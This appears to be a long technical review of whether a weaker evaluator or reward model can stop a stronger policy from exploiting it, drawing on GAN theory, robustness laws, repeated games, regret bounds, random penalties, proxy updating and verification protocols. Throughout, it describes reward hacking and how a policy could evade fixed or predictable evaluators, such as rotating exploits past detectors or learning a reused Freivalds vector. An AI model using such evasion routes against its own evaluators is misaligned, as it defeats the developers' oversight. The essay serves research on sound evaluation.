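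Suppose the real outputs are sequences of 1,000 fair coin flips, and each discriminator looks at one position, scoring heads 1 and tails 0. A generator that produces only two sequences, all heads and all tails, each half the time, has the right frequency of heads at every position. The distance is therefore zero, and retraining doesn't help because it can only move the discriminator to another position where the frequency is also right. A class that can also compare two positions detects this generator, because real flips at two positions agree half the time and the generator's always agree. But that class would not detect a generator that produces 1,024 well-chosen sequences of the roughly 10³⁰¹ possible.

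### A million parameters and 100 million outputs

Arora and colleagues prove that every discriminator of limited size can fail to detect a generator's lack of diversity. If the discriminator has p parameters, a generator can produce only about p/ε² different outputs, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, and still come within ε of the real distribution in discriminator-induced distance. This holds almost certainly when those outputs are drawn at random from the real distribution and the generator produces each equally often. For p = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, that is 1,000,000 ÷ 0.01, or about 100 million outputs. There are far more possible images of human faces, counting every combination of features, expression, pose and lighting.

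The proof works by counting discriminators. For any one setting of the discriminator's parameters, the average score over m random outputs misses the true average by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the million parameters had 1,000 distinguishable values. There would then be 1,000 to the power of 1,000,000 discriminators, or about e^(6.9 million). Once 2mε² exceeds 6.9 million, some sample has an average score within ε of the true average for every one of them. With ε = 0.1, that takes about 350 million outputs. The logarithms in the theorem account for the difference between this figure and 100 million.

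Retraining doesn't help because the bound holds for all settings of the discriminator's parameters at once, including any that retraining could reach. Arora and colleagues note that giving the discriminator many more real examples doesn't help either, since its limitation is the number of parameters. Making it larger does help, but the number of outputs needed to fool it grows only in proportion to its size. With 10 million parameters, about a billion outputs would be enough.

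The generator in this result is far larger than the discriminator it fools. Arora and colleagues build it by combining about p/ε² smaller networks, each with about p parameters, for a total of about p²/ε². In the example, that is 100 trillion parameters, 100 million times as many as the discriminator has. A smaller generator might also succeed, but this construction doesn't show that a policy of the evaluator's own size can fool it. The result also shows only that such a generator exists, and Arora and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training would find it.

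The other fault goes undetected. Each of the 100 million outputs is a genuine sample from the real distribution, so none is faulty on its own. If somebody had rated the quality of every possible output in advance, the average rating over the sample would almost certainly be very close to the average over the whole distribution, so the exploitation gap would be about zero. The generator has lost variety, which matters if the designers want varied faces or stories, but much less if they want correct answers to arithmetic questions.

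The loss of variety occurs in practice. In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) estimated how many distinct faces several trained GANs could produce. They used the birthday paradox, which implies that if a generator has N equally likely outputs, a batch of about √N will probably contain a duplicate. A program picked out the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, and people checked whether any pair showed effectively the same face. For a standard design called DCGAN, batches of about 400 had duplicates at least half the time, which suggests fewer than 160,000 distinct faces, compared with over 200,000 images in the training set. The duplicates were not copies of training images, so the generator had not simply memorised them.

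Arora and Zhang then varied the discriminator's size over a 64-fold range with the other settings fixed. The number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off, as one would expect if the generator were producing just enough variety to score well with the discriminator. They call this a crude first test. ALI, another design, produced up to about a million distinct faces with a discriminator roughly the size of DCGAN's, so size was not the only influence.

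### Why a larger discriminator can be a worse evaluator

The counting argument also shows that a verdict reached on a sample of real examples will hold for fresh examples if the sample looks like the whole real distribution under every setting of the discriminator. This is called *generalisation*, and it fails when the discriminator is too flexible.

Arora and colleagues illustrate the failure with two samples from the same high-dimensional bell curve. One stands for the real examples and the other for the outputs of a perfect generator. The two samples remain more than 1 apart in Wasserstein distance, on a scale where a typical output has length 1, for any number of examples that developers could realistically collect. In high dimensions, almost every generated point is far from every real example, so a flexible discriminator can give high scores close to the real examples and low scores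 everywhere else. It would go on penalising a generator that had nothing left to fix, and it would reward one that merely copied the training examples. (An overly strong discriminator can also leave the generator with too weak a learning signal, which is a separate problem.)

A discriminator of moderate size avoids this, and the guarantee holds through repeated retraining. Arora and colleagues show that developers can reuse the same real examples in every round, because the generator learns about them only through the discriminator. The logarithm of the number of rounds must be at most p, the number of discriminator parameters, and much smaller than the dimension of the outputs. The logarithm of a million is about 14, so this hardly restricts training on images.

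Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*, describe the resulting trade-off. The class of discriminators has to be large enough to detect real differences and small enough not to react to accidents of the sample. They compare the trained generator's distance from the real distribution with the smallest distance that any generator of its design could achieve, and prove that the excess is at most the sum of three terms:

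- twice the complexity of the discriminator class, measured by how well it could fit random labels on the same number of examples
- a sampling error, which shrinks like one over the square root of the number of examples
- the amount by which training fell short of its optimum

None of these results depends on the generator's size. For a given number of examples, a small enough class of discriminators generalises against a generator of any size.

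This bound measures success by the discriminator's own distance, so it does not refute the claim that the evaluator must stay ahead. A discriminator that gave every output 0.5 would satisfy it perfectly and constrain nothing. Zhang and colleagues also prove a result that is closer to a guarantee about true quality. If quality is a weighted sum of scores that the discriminator could give under various settings, the average quality of real and generated outputs differs by at most the distance times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For example, if quality is three times one such score plus twice another, and the distance is 0.01, average quality can differ by at most 0.05. A larger generator cannot push the difference past this limit, provided the discriminators can express what the designers care about and the distance stays small.

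Whether an evaluator can express a difference is a matter of degree. Zhang and colleagues show that even with a single-neuron discriminator, two distributions must be identical if no setting of the neuron finds a difference between them. The largest difference that any setting finds is the single-neuron distance. Training never brings this distance to exactly zero, and what a small distance rules out depends on the dimension d of the outputs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they show that a close relative of the Wasserstein distance is at most the single-neuron distance raised to the power 2/(d + 3). If the single-neuron distance is 0.01, the bound is 0.1 in one dimension but about 0.91 in a hundred dimensions, which rules out very little. A difference that an evaluator can detect in principle may therefore be too faint to detect in practice.

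The generator's size matters again if one measures the damage by the KL divergence between the real and generated distributions, which is large when the generator hardly ever produces outputs that are common in the real distribution. For every generator that training might produce, the logarithm of the ratio between real and generated probabilities must then be a weighted sum of discriminator scores. A larger set of possible generators usually means more such ratios, so the discriminators must be more expressive. In this setting, whether the evaluator has to grow with the policy depends on how strict a measure of success the designers choose.

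### Discriminators designed for one class of generators

An evaluator doesn't have to detect every fault if the policy it scores can produce only some of them. In *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018) look for discriminators that are strong against one class of generators but may fail completely outside it. Their requirement, *restricted approximability*, is that for every generator in the class, the discriminator-induced distance is small if and only if the Wasserstein distance is small.

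Single-neuron discriminators are enough to tell apart distributions in the simplest class considered, bell curves with limited means and spreads. In d dimensions, the single-neuron distance is at least about 1/√d of the Wasserstein distance when the curves spread equally in all directions. With a hundred dimensions and a single-neuron distance of 0.01, the Wasserstein distance is therefore at most about 0.1, ignoring constants, compared with a bound of 0.91 for arbitrary distributions. The evaluators are nearly the same in both cases, so the improvement comes from restricting what the generator can produce.

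Bai and colleagues also cover neural generators whose every step is reversible. For these, a discriminator with at most two more layers than the generator and about twice as many parameters is enough. To judge how probable an output is under a candidate generator, the discriminator runs that generator backwards to recover the random numbers that would have produced the output, then calculates how likely those numbers were. This evaluator is somewhat larger than the policy, but Bai and colleagues don't prove that it has to be. Much of its power comes from information about the policy's architecture that its designers build in. A general-purpose network with twice the policy's parameters might not do nearly as well.

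These results also suggest a different explanation for the repeated faces. Bai and colleagues conjecture that GANs lack variety because training fails to find the best generator and discriminator, rather than because the discriminator is too small. They note that a freshly trained discriminator can often still distinguish a GAN's outputs from real data, so the original discriminator had not reached the limit of its class. In their experiments on simple two-dimensional curves, ordinary discriminators about the same size as the generators gave distances that closely followed the Wasserstein distance. The two explanations are compatible, since training could fail in one system and discriminator size could be the limit in another. But the near-proportional growth that Arora and Zhang found isn't enough to show that their discriminators had run out of capacity.

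### A simple generator that fools much larger discriminators

Bai and colleagues need their restrictions because an unrestricted generator might behave like a cipher. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves this under the standard cryptographic assumption that *local pseudorandom generators* exist. These are simple procedures that stretch a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. Each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

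Under this assumption, some generators with a small, fixed number of layers fool every discriminator of polynomial size, meaning any whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the generator's random input. This includes discriminators much deeper and larger than the generator. Yet the generated distribution stays a fixed Wasserstein distance from the real one, however large the problem becomes.

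A generator that stretches 100 random bits to 200 can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, so it misses all but about one in 10³⁰. A discriminator that could list all the generator's strings could distinguish them from random ones, but the list grows exponentially with the length of the input. Chen and colleagues built a candidate generator of this kind, and a neural discriminator trained by standard methods failed to distinguish its outputs from random strings.

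This result counts against the idea that an evaluator only needs to be larger than the policy. The same example suggests that it might also need to see the random bits that went into the generator, so that it could repeat the calculation and confirm where the output came from with very little computation. The practical importance of the result is less clear, because Chen and colleagues design the generator by hand. They don't show that training a generator against a discriminator would lead it to invent a cipher, so the exploit may exist but be unreachable through training.

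### A minimum size that doesn't depend on the policy

An evaluator may be able to register every difference that matters and still be easy to exploit because its scores are too steep. If adding one word to an answer can raise the score by several points, a policy can gain a lot by adding that word. The *Lipschitz constant* measures the worst case, as the largest change in score per unit of change in the input. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a network has to be large to fit noisy data without becoming steep. Up to logarithmic factors,

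Lipschitz constant ≥ roughly ε × √(nd/p)

where n is the number of training examples, d is the dimension of the inputs, p is the number of parameters, and ε is how far the network's error falls below the noise in the labels. To keep the Lipschitz constant moderate, p has to be about n × d. With 100,000 labels and inputs of dimension 100, that is 10 million parameters. An evaluator with 100,000 parameters that fitted the same labels equally closely could be no less than about ten times as steep.

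The proof works by counting functions, much like the proof about discriminators. In high dimensions, a function that changes slowly takes nearly the same value on most inputs, so it is unlikely to fit random labels. The chance that a given one with Lipschitz constant L fits n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A class with p parameters contains roughly e^p distinct functions, again ignoring logarithms, so if p is much smaller than nd/L², probably none of them fits.

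The formula for the minimum size of a smooth evaluator has no term for the policy being scored, so the minimum is the same whether the policy has a million parameters or a trillion. Retraining can raise the minimum, however, if developers keep adding labels and fit all of them closely. In the loop that Wolf and colleagues ran, labeling 1,000 prompts per round would produce 100,000 labeled prompts after a hundred rounds, and a smooth fit would need a hundred times as many parameters. The policy's size affects the minimum only indirectly, if a stronger policy requires more rounds of correction.

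Training a small evaluator to imitate a large one doesn't avoid the requirement. Bubeck and Sellke show that such distillation improves the trade-off by at most a factor logarithmic in the size of the large network. Stopping training early may avoid the requirement, since the law applies only to networks whose error falls below the noise level. For a reward model trained on the choices of people who often disagree, that would mean stopping before it reproduces every individual choice.

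It is uncertain how well the law predicts the size of real networks. Bubeck and Sellke compare it with earlier experiments on handwritten digits, in which networks became resistant to small changes in the image at somewhere between about 200,000 and 3 million parameters. The law's estimate is 1 to 10 million, if the effective dimension of the images is between 15 and 150. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the estimate is 10 to 100 billion, while the networks that researchers were then training for robustness had 0.1 to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, partly because nobody knows the effective dimension of such data. The estimate would be at least as difficult for text.

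Later work extends the law to more settings. Bubeck and Sellke assumed that the network's weights have limited size, and found three-layer networks with unlimited weights that violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that two-layer networks with a common type of activation obey it without that limit, up to one logarithmic factor. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) relaxes four other assumptions, including the independence of the training examples. Relaxing independence is relevant to co-adaptation, where each round's examples depend on earlier training. But the result still requires the examples to come from a process whose overall distribution stays constant, and a policy's outputs change as it trains.

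Meeting the minimum size also doesn't make an evaluator robust. Peter cites work in which models that train only their final layer remained fragile no matter how many parameters they had. An evaluator below the minimum size is steep somewhere, but a particular policy may never reach that region.

### From discriminators to reward models

The negative results carry over most directly to reward models. If two policies' outputs have nearly the same average score under every setting of a reward model's parameters, no retraining can make it clearly prefer either policy, whatever the label source knows. This result doesn't require real examples. The law of robustness also carries over, to the extent that its assumptions hold, because it concerns any network that fits noisy labels.

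The positive results rely on the discriminator having samples of exactly what the designers want, which a reward model often lacks. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee limits how far average quality can fall below the quality of those samples. For a chatbot learning to write like a good human teacher, developers can collect real lessons and train the evaluator to distinguish them from the chatbot's. If the chatbot starts to produce explanations better than any teacher's, there are no real examples of that quality, and an evaluator that kept scoring the teachers' lessons higher would penalise the improvement. The label source then has to judge the new explanations directly, and its mistakes enter the evaluator's training. A GAN has no equivalent source of error, because developers always know which examples are real.

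The goals of training also differ. A generator that reproduces the real distribution exactly cannot do better against a perfectly retrained discriminator, so its training has a natural stopping point. Training against a reward model usually has no such point. Even after the policy matches the best outputs in the training data, optimisation pushes it towards whatever scores higher, including outputs unlike any the label source has judged.

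Discriminator-induced distance assumes the evaluator is perfectly retrained against the current policy, whereas corrections in the co-adaptation loop arrive a round late. A failure that persists under perfect retraining will also persist in the real loop. But a guarantee like Bai and colleagues' applies only if developers can bring the evaluator close to its best setting before the policy has moved far.

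## Can a weaker evaluator hold its own in a repeated game?

Co-adaptation is a repeated game between the policy and the evaluator, and in such a game the weaker side can sometimes do as well as an equal would. What a weaker evaluator needs to do this depends on what it lacks, which may be memory of earlier rounds, knowledge of which detector to trust, computation to run every check, or coverage of everything the designers value.

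### Machines with limited memory

Suppose the policy can use either of two exploits, A or B, and the evaluator can check for only one per round. The evaluator wins the round if it checks for the exploit the policy uses, and otherwise the policy wins. This is the children's game of odds and evens. A side that chooses by coin toss wins half the rounds on average, whatever the other side does, so the *value* of a single round is an even chance of winning for each side.

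In the repeated version, each side is a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The current state determines the machine's move, and the opponent's move then determines the next state. The number of states limits how much of the game so far can affect the machine's moves. This is a kind of size, but it measures memory of earlier rounds and doesn't affect how well the machine judges an output.

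A small machine looks vulnerable because it has to repeat itself. As long as a machine with 100 states keeps losing, its next state depends only on its current one, so within 100 rounds it returns to an earlier state and repeats the same moves. An opponent with enough memory could learn the pattern and win every round from then on.

To gain a lasting advantage, a machine must be exponentially larger than its opponent, as Neyman and Spencer (2008) point out in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*. Ben-Porath (1993) proved in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* that as both machines grow, the average result approaches the value of a single round, even if one machine has n states and the other has n² or n¹⁰. For odds and evens, Neyman and Spencer place the threshold for near-perfect prediction at about 2ⁿ states. A machine with 2.001ⁿ states wins almost every round against one with n, and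 a machine with 1.999ⁿ does nearly as well. How well a machine with 1.5ⁿ states would do is an open question. If each side has ten moves instead of two, the threshold for some games rises to 10ⁿ.

Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, studied how many states a machine needs to win all but a finite number of rounds. The answer depends on how much its designer knows about the opponent. Against a machine with 100 states, his proofs give these figures:

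| What the designer knows | States needed to win almost always |
|---|---|
| Everything about the opponent | at most 100 |
| Everything except its starting state | at most 10,000 |
| Only that it has 100 states | between about 10³⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ |

The minimum in the last row is so high because the opponent might be repeating any sequence of 100 moves. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such sequences, or about 2¹⁰⁰/100 if those that differ only in their starting point count as one. To keep winning, the larger machine has to end up in a loop of states that matches the opponent's sequence. Each of the 2¹⁰⁰/100 sequences needs its own loop of at least 100 states, so the machine needs about 2¹⁰⁰ states in total, or 10³⁰.

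Most of the small machine's protection therefore comes from secrecy. Each machine is deterministic, but the theorems about average results let each side pick its machine at random before play begins. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2018) gives a natural reading of this arrangement, in which the agent that plays has limited memory but whoever selects the agent does not. The paper's own construction uses the random choice to hide which machine is in use. Developers could do something similar by drawing a small evaluator at random from a large family. If the policy then trained against that evaluator long enough to work out its design, the relevant figure would be 10,000 states or fewer, not 10³⁰.

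Learning the pattern also takes time. Neyman and Spencer cite a result that an opponent with unlimited memory wins almost every round if the game lasts much longer than n log n rounds. They also cite a conjecture that the same opponent gains almost nothing if the game is much shorter. For n = 100 states, n log n is a few hundred rounds. If the conjecture holds, a small evaluator that developers replace often enough might be safe even from a policy with unlimited memory.

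These results all concern large n, so they don't give an exact win rate for two machines of particular sizes. They also guarantee the evaluator only what it could get in a single round, which may be very little. If its check for exploit B never works, the policy can use B every time, and each round is worth zero to the evaluator, however much memory it has.

### Learning which detector to trust

An evaluator can start with many candidate detectors and learn from its mistakes which to trust. In each round, every detector predicts whether an output is an exploit, the evaluator gives a verdict, and the label source then reveals the correct label. A round covers one output, not one cycle of retraining.

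If one of the detectors is always right, the evaluator can simply follow the majority of those that have made no mistakes so far. Each time that majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining detectors are eliminated. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, use this *halving* argument to show that an evaluator with N detectors makes at most log₂ N mistakes, rounded down, however long the game lasts. That is at most 9 mistakes with 1,000 detectors and 19 with a million.

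This bound does not depend on the policy's capacity, and it holds even if the policy knows the method and tries to defeat it. But capacity can still matter, because the bound assumes that one candidate detector is always right, and a stronger policy may find exploits that every candidate misses. Adding candidates makes this assumption easier to meet and raises the bound on mistakes only slowly, but each judgement then takes more computation because the evaluator has to consult every surviving detector. If the candidates were all the possible settings of a network with a million parameters, each with 1,000 distinguishable values, the bound would be about 10 million mistakes and the method would be far too slow to run.

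When no detector is perfect, discarding each one at its first error would soon leave none. The evaluator can instead give every detector a weight and reduce the weight by a fixed percentage after each mistake. For each output, it picks a detector at random, with probability proportional to weight, and adopts that detector's verdict. Its *regret* is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best single detector in hindsight. After T rounds, with the best choice of percentage,

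expected regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

With 1,000 detectors and 10,000 rounds, cutting a detector's weight by about 7% after each error limits the evaluator to about 186 more mistakes, on average, than the best detector makes. If the best detector errs on 5% of the outputs, or 500 times, the evaluator errs at most 686 times on average. Whenever the evaluator is likely to be wrong, detectors with a large share of the weight are wrong too, so the total weight shrinks. The total can never fall below the best detector's weight, so this cannot happen much more often than the best detector errs.

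Regret of this kind grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the excess mistakes fade from about 19 per hundred outputs over the first 100 rounds to fewer than 2 per hundred over 10,000. No method can improve on the formula in general. If the labels were coin tosses, every evaluator would be wrong half the time, but the luckiest of 1,000 detectors would do somewhat better by chance. (The bound is lower if the best detector is good. If developers know in advance that it will make only 100 mistakes, they can tune the method to a regret of at most 44.)

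The evaluator has to choose at random. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) describes *Cover's impossibility result*, which is that an opponent who knows a deterministic method can defeat it in every round. The policy works out the verdict in advance, uses an exploit whenever the evaluator would pass the output, and answers honestly whenever the evaluator would flag it. The evaluator is then wrong in all 10,000 rounds. If one candidate flags everything and another flags nothing, one of them is right at least 5,000 times, so the regret is at least 5,000. According to *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023), only randomised learners can keep regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds. Randomising still works if the policy knows the probabilities, as long as it does not know which detector the evaluator has drawn.

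Low regret is a limited guarantee, because regret compares the evaluator with each detector on the outputs that the policy produced. If a single detector had been doing the scoring, the policy would have produced different outputs. With ten exploits and ten detectors that each register one exploit, a policy that rotates through all ten exploits gets past each detector 90% of the time, so an evaluator with no regret could still miss 90% of the exploits. The guarantee is useful only if a single detector registers most of the exploits available to the policy.

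The method also needs a true label after each round, which is expensive. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) examines how many labels an evaluator needs. In the worst case, the number grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, and labelling only one output in a hundred makes the smallest achievable regret about ten times as large. If one detector beats all the others by a margin Δ in every round, √T/Δ² labels are enough, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 rounds and a margin of 0.5, that is about 400 labels.

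Their evaluator saves labels by requesting them mainly when the detectors disagree. If detectors with a share x of the weight predict an exploit, the probability of a request is roughly 4x(1 − x). An even split always leads to a request, a 90–10 split does about 36% of the time, and a 99–1 split about 4% of the time. This works well for finding the best detector, but it is a problem when the policy is looking for weaknesses. If an exploit falls in a blind spot that all the detectors share, they agree that the output is fine, and the evaluator hardly ever requests the label that would expose it.

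### Random penalties

Randomness can also make up for a shortage of computation per judgement. Suppose an exploit raises the score by g when the evaluator misses it and costs the policy f when the evaluator catches it, with no gain in that case. If p is the probability of detection, the exploit lowers the average score when

p × f > (1 − p) × g, or equivalently p > g/(g + f)

The plagiarised story gains the policy one point and has a 1% chance of being detected. The penalty now has to exceed 99 points rather than the earlier 100, because the policy loses that point when the evaluator catches it.

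This rule changes the result of the toy case with fixed penalties, where an evaluator that could hold four penalties at once failed in every round against a policy that could reach five exploits. If the evaluator instead draws its four penalties at random for each output it scores, it catches any given exploit 40% of the time, even when the policy can reach all ten. A penalty of more than 1.5 times the gain then makes all ten unprofitable. With a gain of 1 point and a penalty of 2, using an exploit changes the score by 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 points on average, so the policy scores higher on average by answering honestly.

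Random drawing works only if the policy's output cannot depend on which penalties are in force. If the evaluator drew four penalties at the start of a round and kept them while the developers optimised the policy, ten trial outputs would reveal the six unpenalised exploits, and optimisation would move the policy towards them. A fixed rotation has the same defect once the policy has learned the schedule. The evaluator therefore has to redraw for each output, or at least each small batch, so that the policy's training depends on the average over many draws. On average, four random penalties have the same effect as ten permanent ones at 40% strength.

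Drawing checks at random means the evaluator doesn't have to run all ten on every output, but someone still has to build all ten.

An evaluator's average catch rate across exploits can be misleading, because optimisation favours the exploit with the highest expected score. Suppose the evaluator draws four of nine checks at random, each of which catches a different exploit, and has no check for a tenth. It catches each of the first nine exploits 44% of the time and averages 40% over all ten, but a policy that finds the tenth can use it every time without being penalised. The condition p > g/(g + f) therefore has to hold separately for every exploit the policy can reach. When the gains are equal, it is enough to test the condition on the exploit the evaluator is least likely to catch.

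When the gains differ, the evaluator should check for the more profitable exploits more often. For the five unequal exploits in the earlier example, with their gaps treated as gains and a penalty of 10 points, the detection probabilities have to exceed these values:

| Gain from the exploit | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 1 | 9% |

The evaluator has to run an average of 1.32 checks on each output, which is the sum of the probabilities. Two randomly chosen penalties at a time are therefore enough to make all five exploits unprofitable, whereas four permanent penalties still left the policy with the smallest exploit.

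Larger penalties would reduce the number of checks further, but they make each false alarm more harmful. If an output has a 40% chance of a penalty when it contains an exploit and a 10% chance when it is honest, the penalty must exceed twice the gain before honesty scores higher on average, compared with 1.5 times if there were no false alarms. If honest outputs are penalized as often as exploits, no penalty works. In the plagiarism example, a 1% false-alarm rate would remove the deterrent and lower the scores of original stories by about a point on average.

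Policies also learn slowly from rare penalties. If the detection probability is 1%, a policy has a 37% chance of using an exploit 100 times without being penalised, and training may reinforce the exploit each time. If it is 40%, the chance of escaping even ten times in a row is 0.6%. When an evaluator relies on rare, severe penalties, the average penalty may be enough to deter the policy, but it takes much more training data to change the policy's behaviour.

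### Updating an incomplete proxy

None of this helps if the score leaves out something the designers value. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang find that a policy facing such a score neglects the missing component, but their evaluator never changes. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a similar problem in which the designers can replace the score as they go.

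In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, and the designers' utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another. The score, or proxy, can depend on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. One of their examples is a recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

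Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement quality at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each, so that utility is 17.6. The designers use revenue plus engagement quality as the proxy. Optimisation shifts resources towards these two attributes, and utility first rises to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes are at 5. If the designers keep the same proxy, revenue and engagement quality continue rising to about 7.1 each while diversity and well-being fall to zero, and utility drops to 14.1. This overoptimisation happens however well or badly the system optimises, provided it eventually reaches the highest proxy score.

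Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a fixed, incomplete proxy can cause unlimited harm. Roughly, the theorem applies when pushing any attribute far enough makes the state impossible or bad, and when some attribute the proxy omits can fall low enough. The first condition typically holds because every attribute has diminishing returns.

A fixed proxy can also fail badly when it omits nothing and is only slightly wrong. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy's only error is a reward at a stepping stone to the real goal, one-twentieth the size of the reward for the goal itself. After reaching the goal, the policy must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn anything more, but it can collect the smaller reward continuously by staying at the stepping stone. The policy that maximises the average proxy reward therefore never leaves the stepping stone.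 Correcting that one reward would solve the problem, so retraining would be very effective here.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the designers of a system with an incomplete proxy check the state at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it, or switch the system off. Without further assumptions, this option doesn't help, because the system might destroy a great deal of community well-being for a negligible increase in revenue before the next check. The only safe choice in the worst case is therefore to switch it off immediately.

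The result becomes positive if the system is *efficient*, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for one in the proxy. The designers then choose the J attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the gain in utility per unit of resource. In the example, sensitivity is 1 divided by twice the attribute's current level, so it starts at 0.25 for revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for the other two. Any efficient trade that raises the proxy also raises utility, because it moves resources from attributes where they add less utility to attributes where they add more.

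This holds only near the current state, because the sensitivities change as the attributes do, so the designers have to choose a new proxy before the system moves too far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system changes the world slowly enough between updates, utility keeps rising until the top J + 1 attributes have equal sensitivities. In the example, the designers should stop when each attribute is at 5, because all four sensitivities are then 0.1.

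The evaluator in this result stays the same size, covering J attributes at a time, and succeeds because it covers the right ones when they matter. Under the stronger assumption that the system leaves every omitted attribute exactly as it was, the designers can reach the best possible state with proxies that cover only two attributes at a time, the most and the least sensitive, however many attributes there are.

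But the designers have to know which attributes matter most at each point, including those the current proxy leaves out. Gaps in what the evaluator covers are harmless because the source of its labels does not have the same gaps. Designers who had never thought of community well-being would never add it, however often they updated the proxy.

### Which of these conditions does real training meet?

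Ordinary training most clearly fails the condition of unpredictability. Developers normally keep the evaluator fixed while they optimise the policy, so the policy plays against a single known machine. The evaluator then has neither the secrecy that protects a small automaton nor the random choice behind the regret bound. Developers who have several evaluators or checks can fix this fairly easily by picking one at random for each batch, but this will not help much if all of them have the same blind spots.

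Developers have the most control over how fast the policy changes. They can shorten the optimisation phase or penalise KL divergence more heavily, so that the policy moves less between updates. This is close to what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require, although a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small change in every attribute that the designers value. No one knows in advance how small the change needs to be.

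The label source usually labels only a sample of outputs, and some of those labels are wrong, whereas the regret bound assumes a correct label after every verdict. Treating each retraining cycle as one round would bring the theory closer to practice but would leave very few rounds. With 1,000 candidates and ten cycles, the bound allows an excess loss of 5.9 out of a possible 10, so it guarantees very little.

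Developers can partly test whether the evaluator's possible settings include a good detector. If an evaluator is trained on plenty of labelled examples of an exploit and still cannot learn to mark it down, either its design has a blind spot or the training method is failing. An evaluator that passes this test on known exploits may still miss a new one.

Ordinary training does not ensure that a policy is efficient in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense. A chatbot may invent a source because doing so raises its score slightly, even when the loss of honesty is large and an accurate answer would have been just as easy to write. Penalizing outputs that the label source has marked as bad will discourage this kind of waste, but only after it has appeared.

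The theorems are too pessimistic about the opponent. They allow for one that knows the evaluator's method and plans many rounds ahead, whereas ordinary optimisation raises the score under the current evaluator without accounting for the next retraining. Unlike a player of odds and evens, the policy can also gain by doing the task well. A small evaluator may therefore resist exploitation in practice even where these guarantees do not apply, but only experiments can show how often.

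## Can a weak judge check a strong policy if the task or an opponent helps?

In a repeated game, a weak evaluator is limited by how good its individual checks are. On some tasks these checks can be very good, because checking an answer takes much less computation than producing it. On other tasks, the evaluator can get help from a second strong system that argues against the policy.

### Checking a matrix product

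Suppose a policy claims that C is the product of two matrices, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The schoolbook method of computing the product takes 1,000 multiplications for each of a million entries, or a billion in all. *Freivalds' test*, named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, checks the claim without computing the product:

1. After the policy has committed to C, the evaluator draws a random column r of 1,000 zeros and ones.
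2. It multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result.
3. It multiplies C by r.
4. It accepts C if the two final columns are equal.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes a million multiplications, and each check does this three times, for a total of about 3 million. A correct C always passes, because A(Br) equals (AB)r, while a wrong C passes at most half the time.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the policy's claimed product C has 51 as its last entry. If r is (1, 1), A(Br) is (41, 93) and Cr is (41, 94), so the evaluator rejects the claim. If r is (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the evaluator accepts the wrong answer. Of the four possible columns r with entries 0 or 1, the two that end in 1 expose the error.

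The same reasoning works for matrices of any size. If C is wrong in row i and column j, and every entry of r except the j-th is fixed, changing the j-th entry from 0 to 1 changes the discrepancy in row i. That discrepancy can therefore be zero for at most one of the two values. A wrong product passes twenty independent checks with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, less than one in a million. These checks take 60 million multiplications, or 6% of the schoolbook total.

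This bound holds however powerful the policy is, but only if the policy commits to C before the evaluator draws r. If developers reused one r throughout training, the policy could learn to pick two entries in the same row of C where r is 1, then add 1 to one and subtract 1 from the other. The errors would cancel, and the wrong answer would pass every time.

### Interactive proofs and debate

An evaluator can sometimes check a claim about something it can't perceive. Suppose a colour-blind evaluator has two socks that are identical except perhaps in colour, and the policy claims that the colours differ. The evaluator hides the socks behind its back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether it swapped them. If the colours differ, the policy can use them to answer correctly every time. If the colours are the same, the policy can only guess, and its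 chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

This is an *interactive proof*, an exchange between a powerful, untrusted prover (here, the policy) and a limited, trusted verifier (the evaluator). It is *complete* if an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and *sound* if no prover can convince the verifier of a false one, except with small probability.

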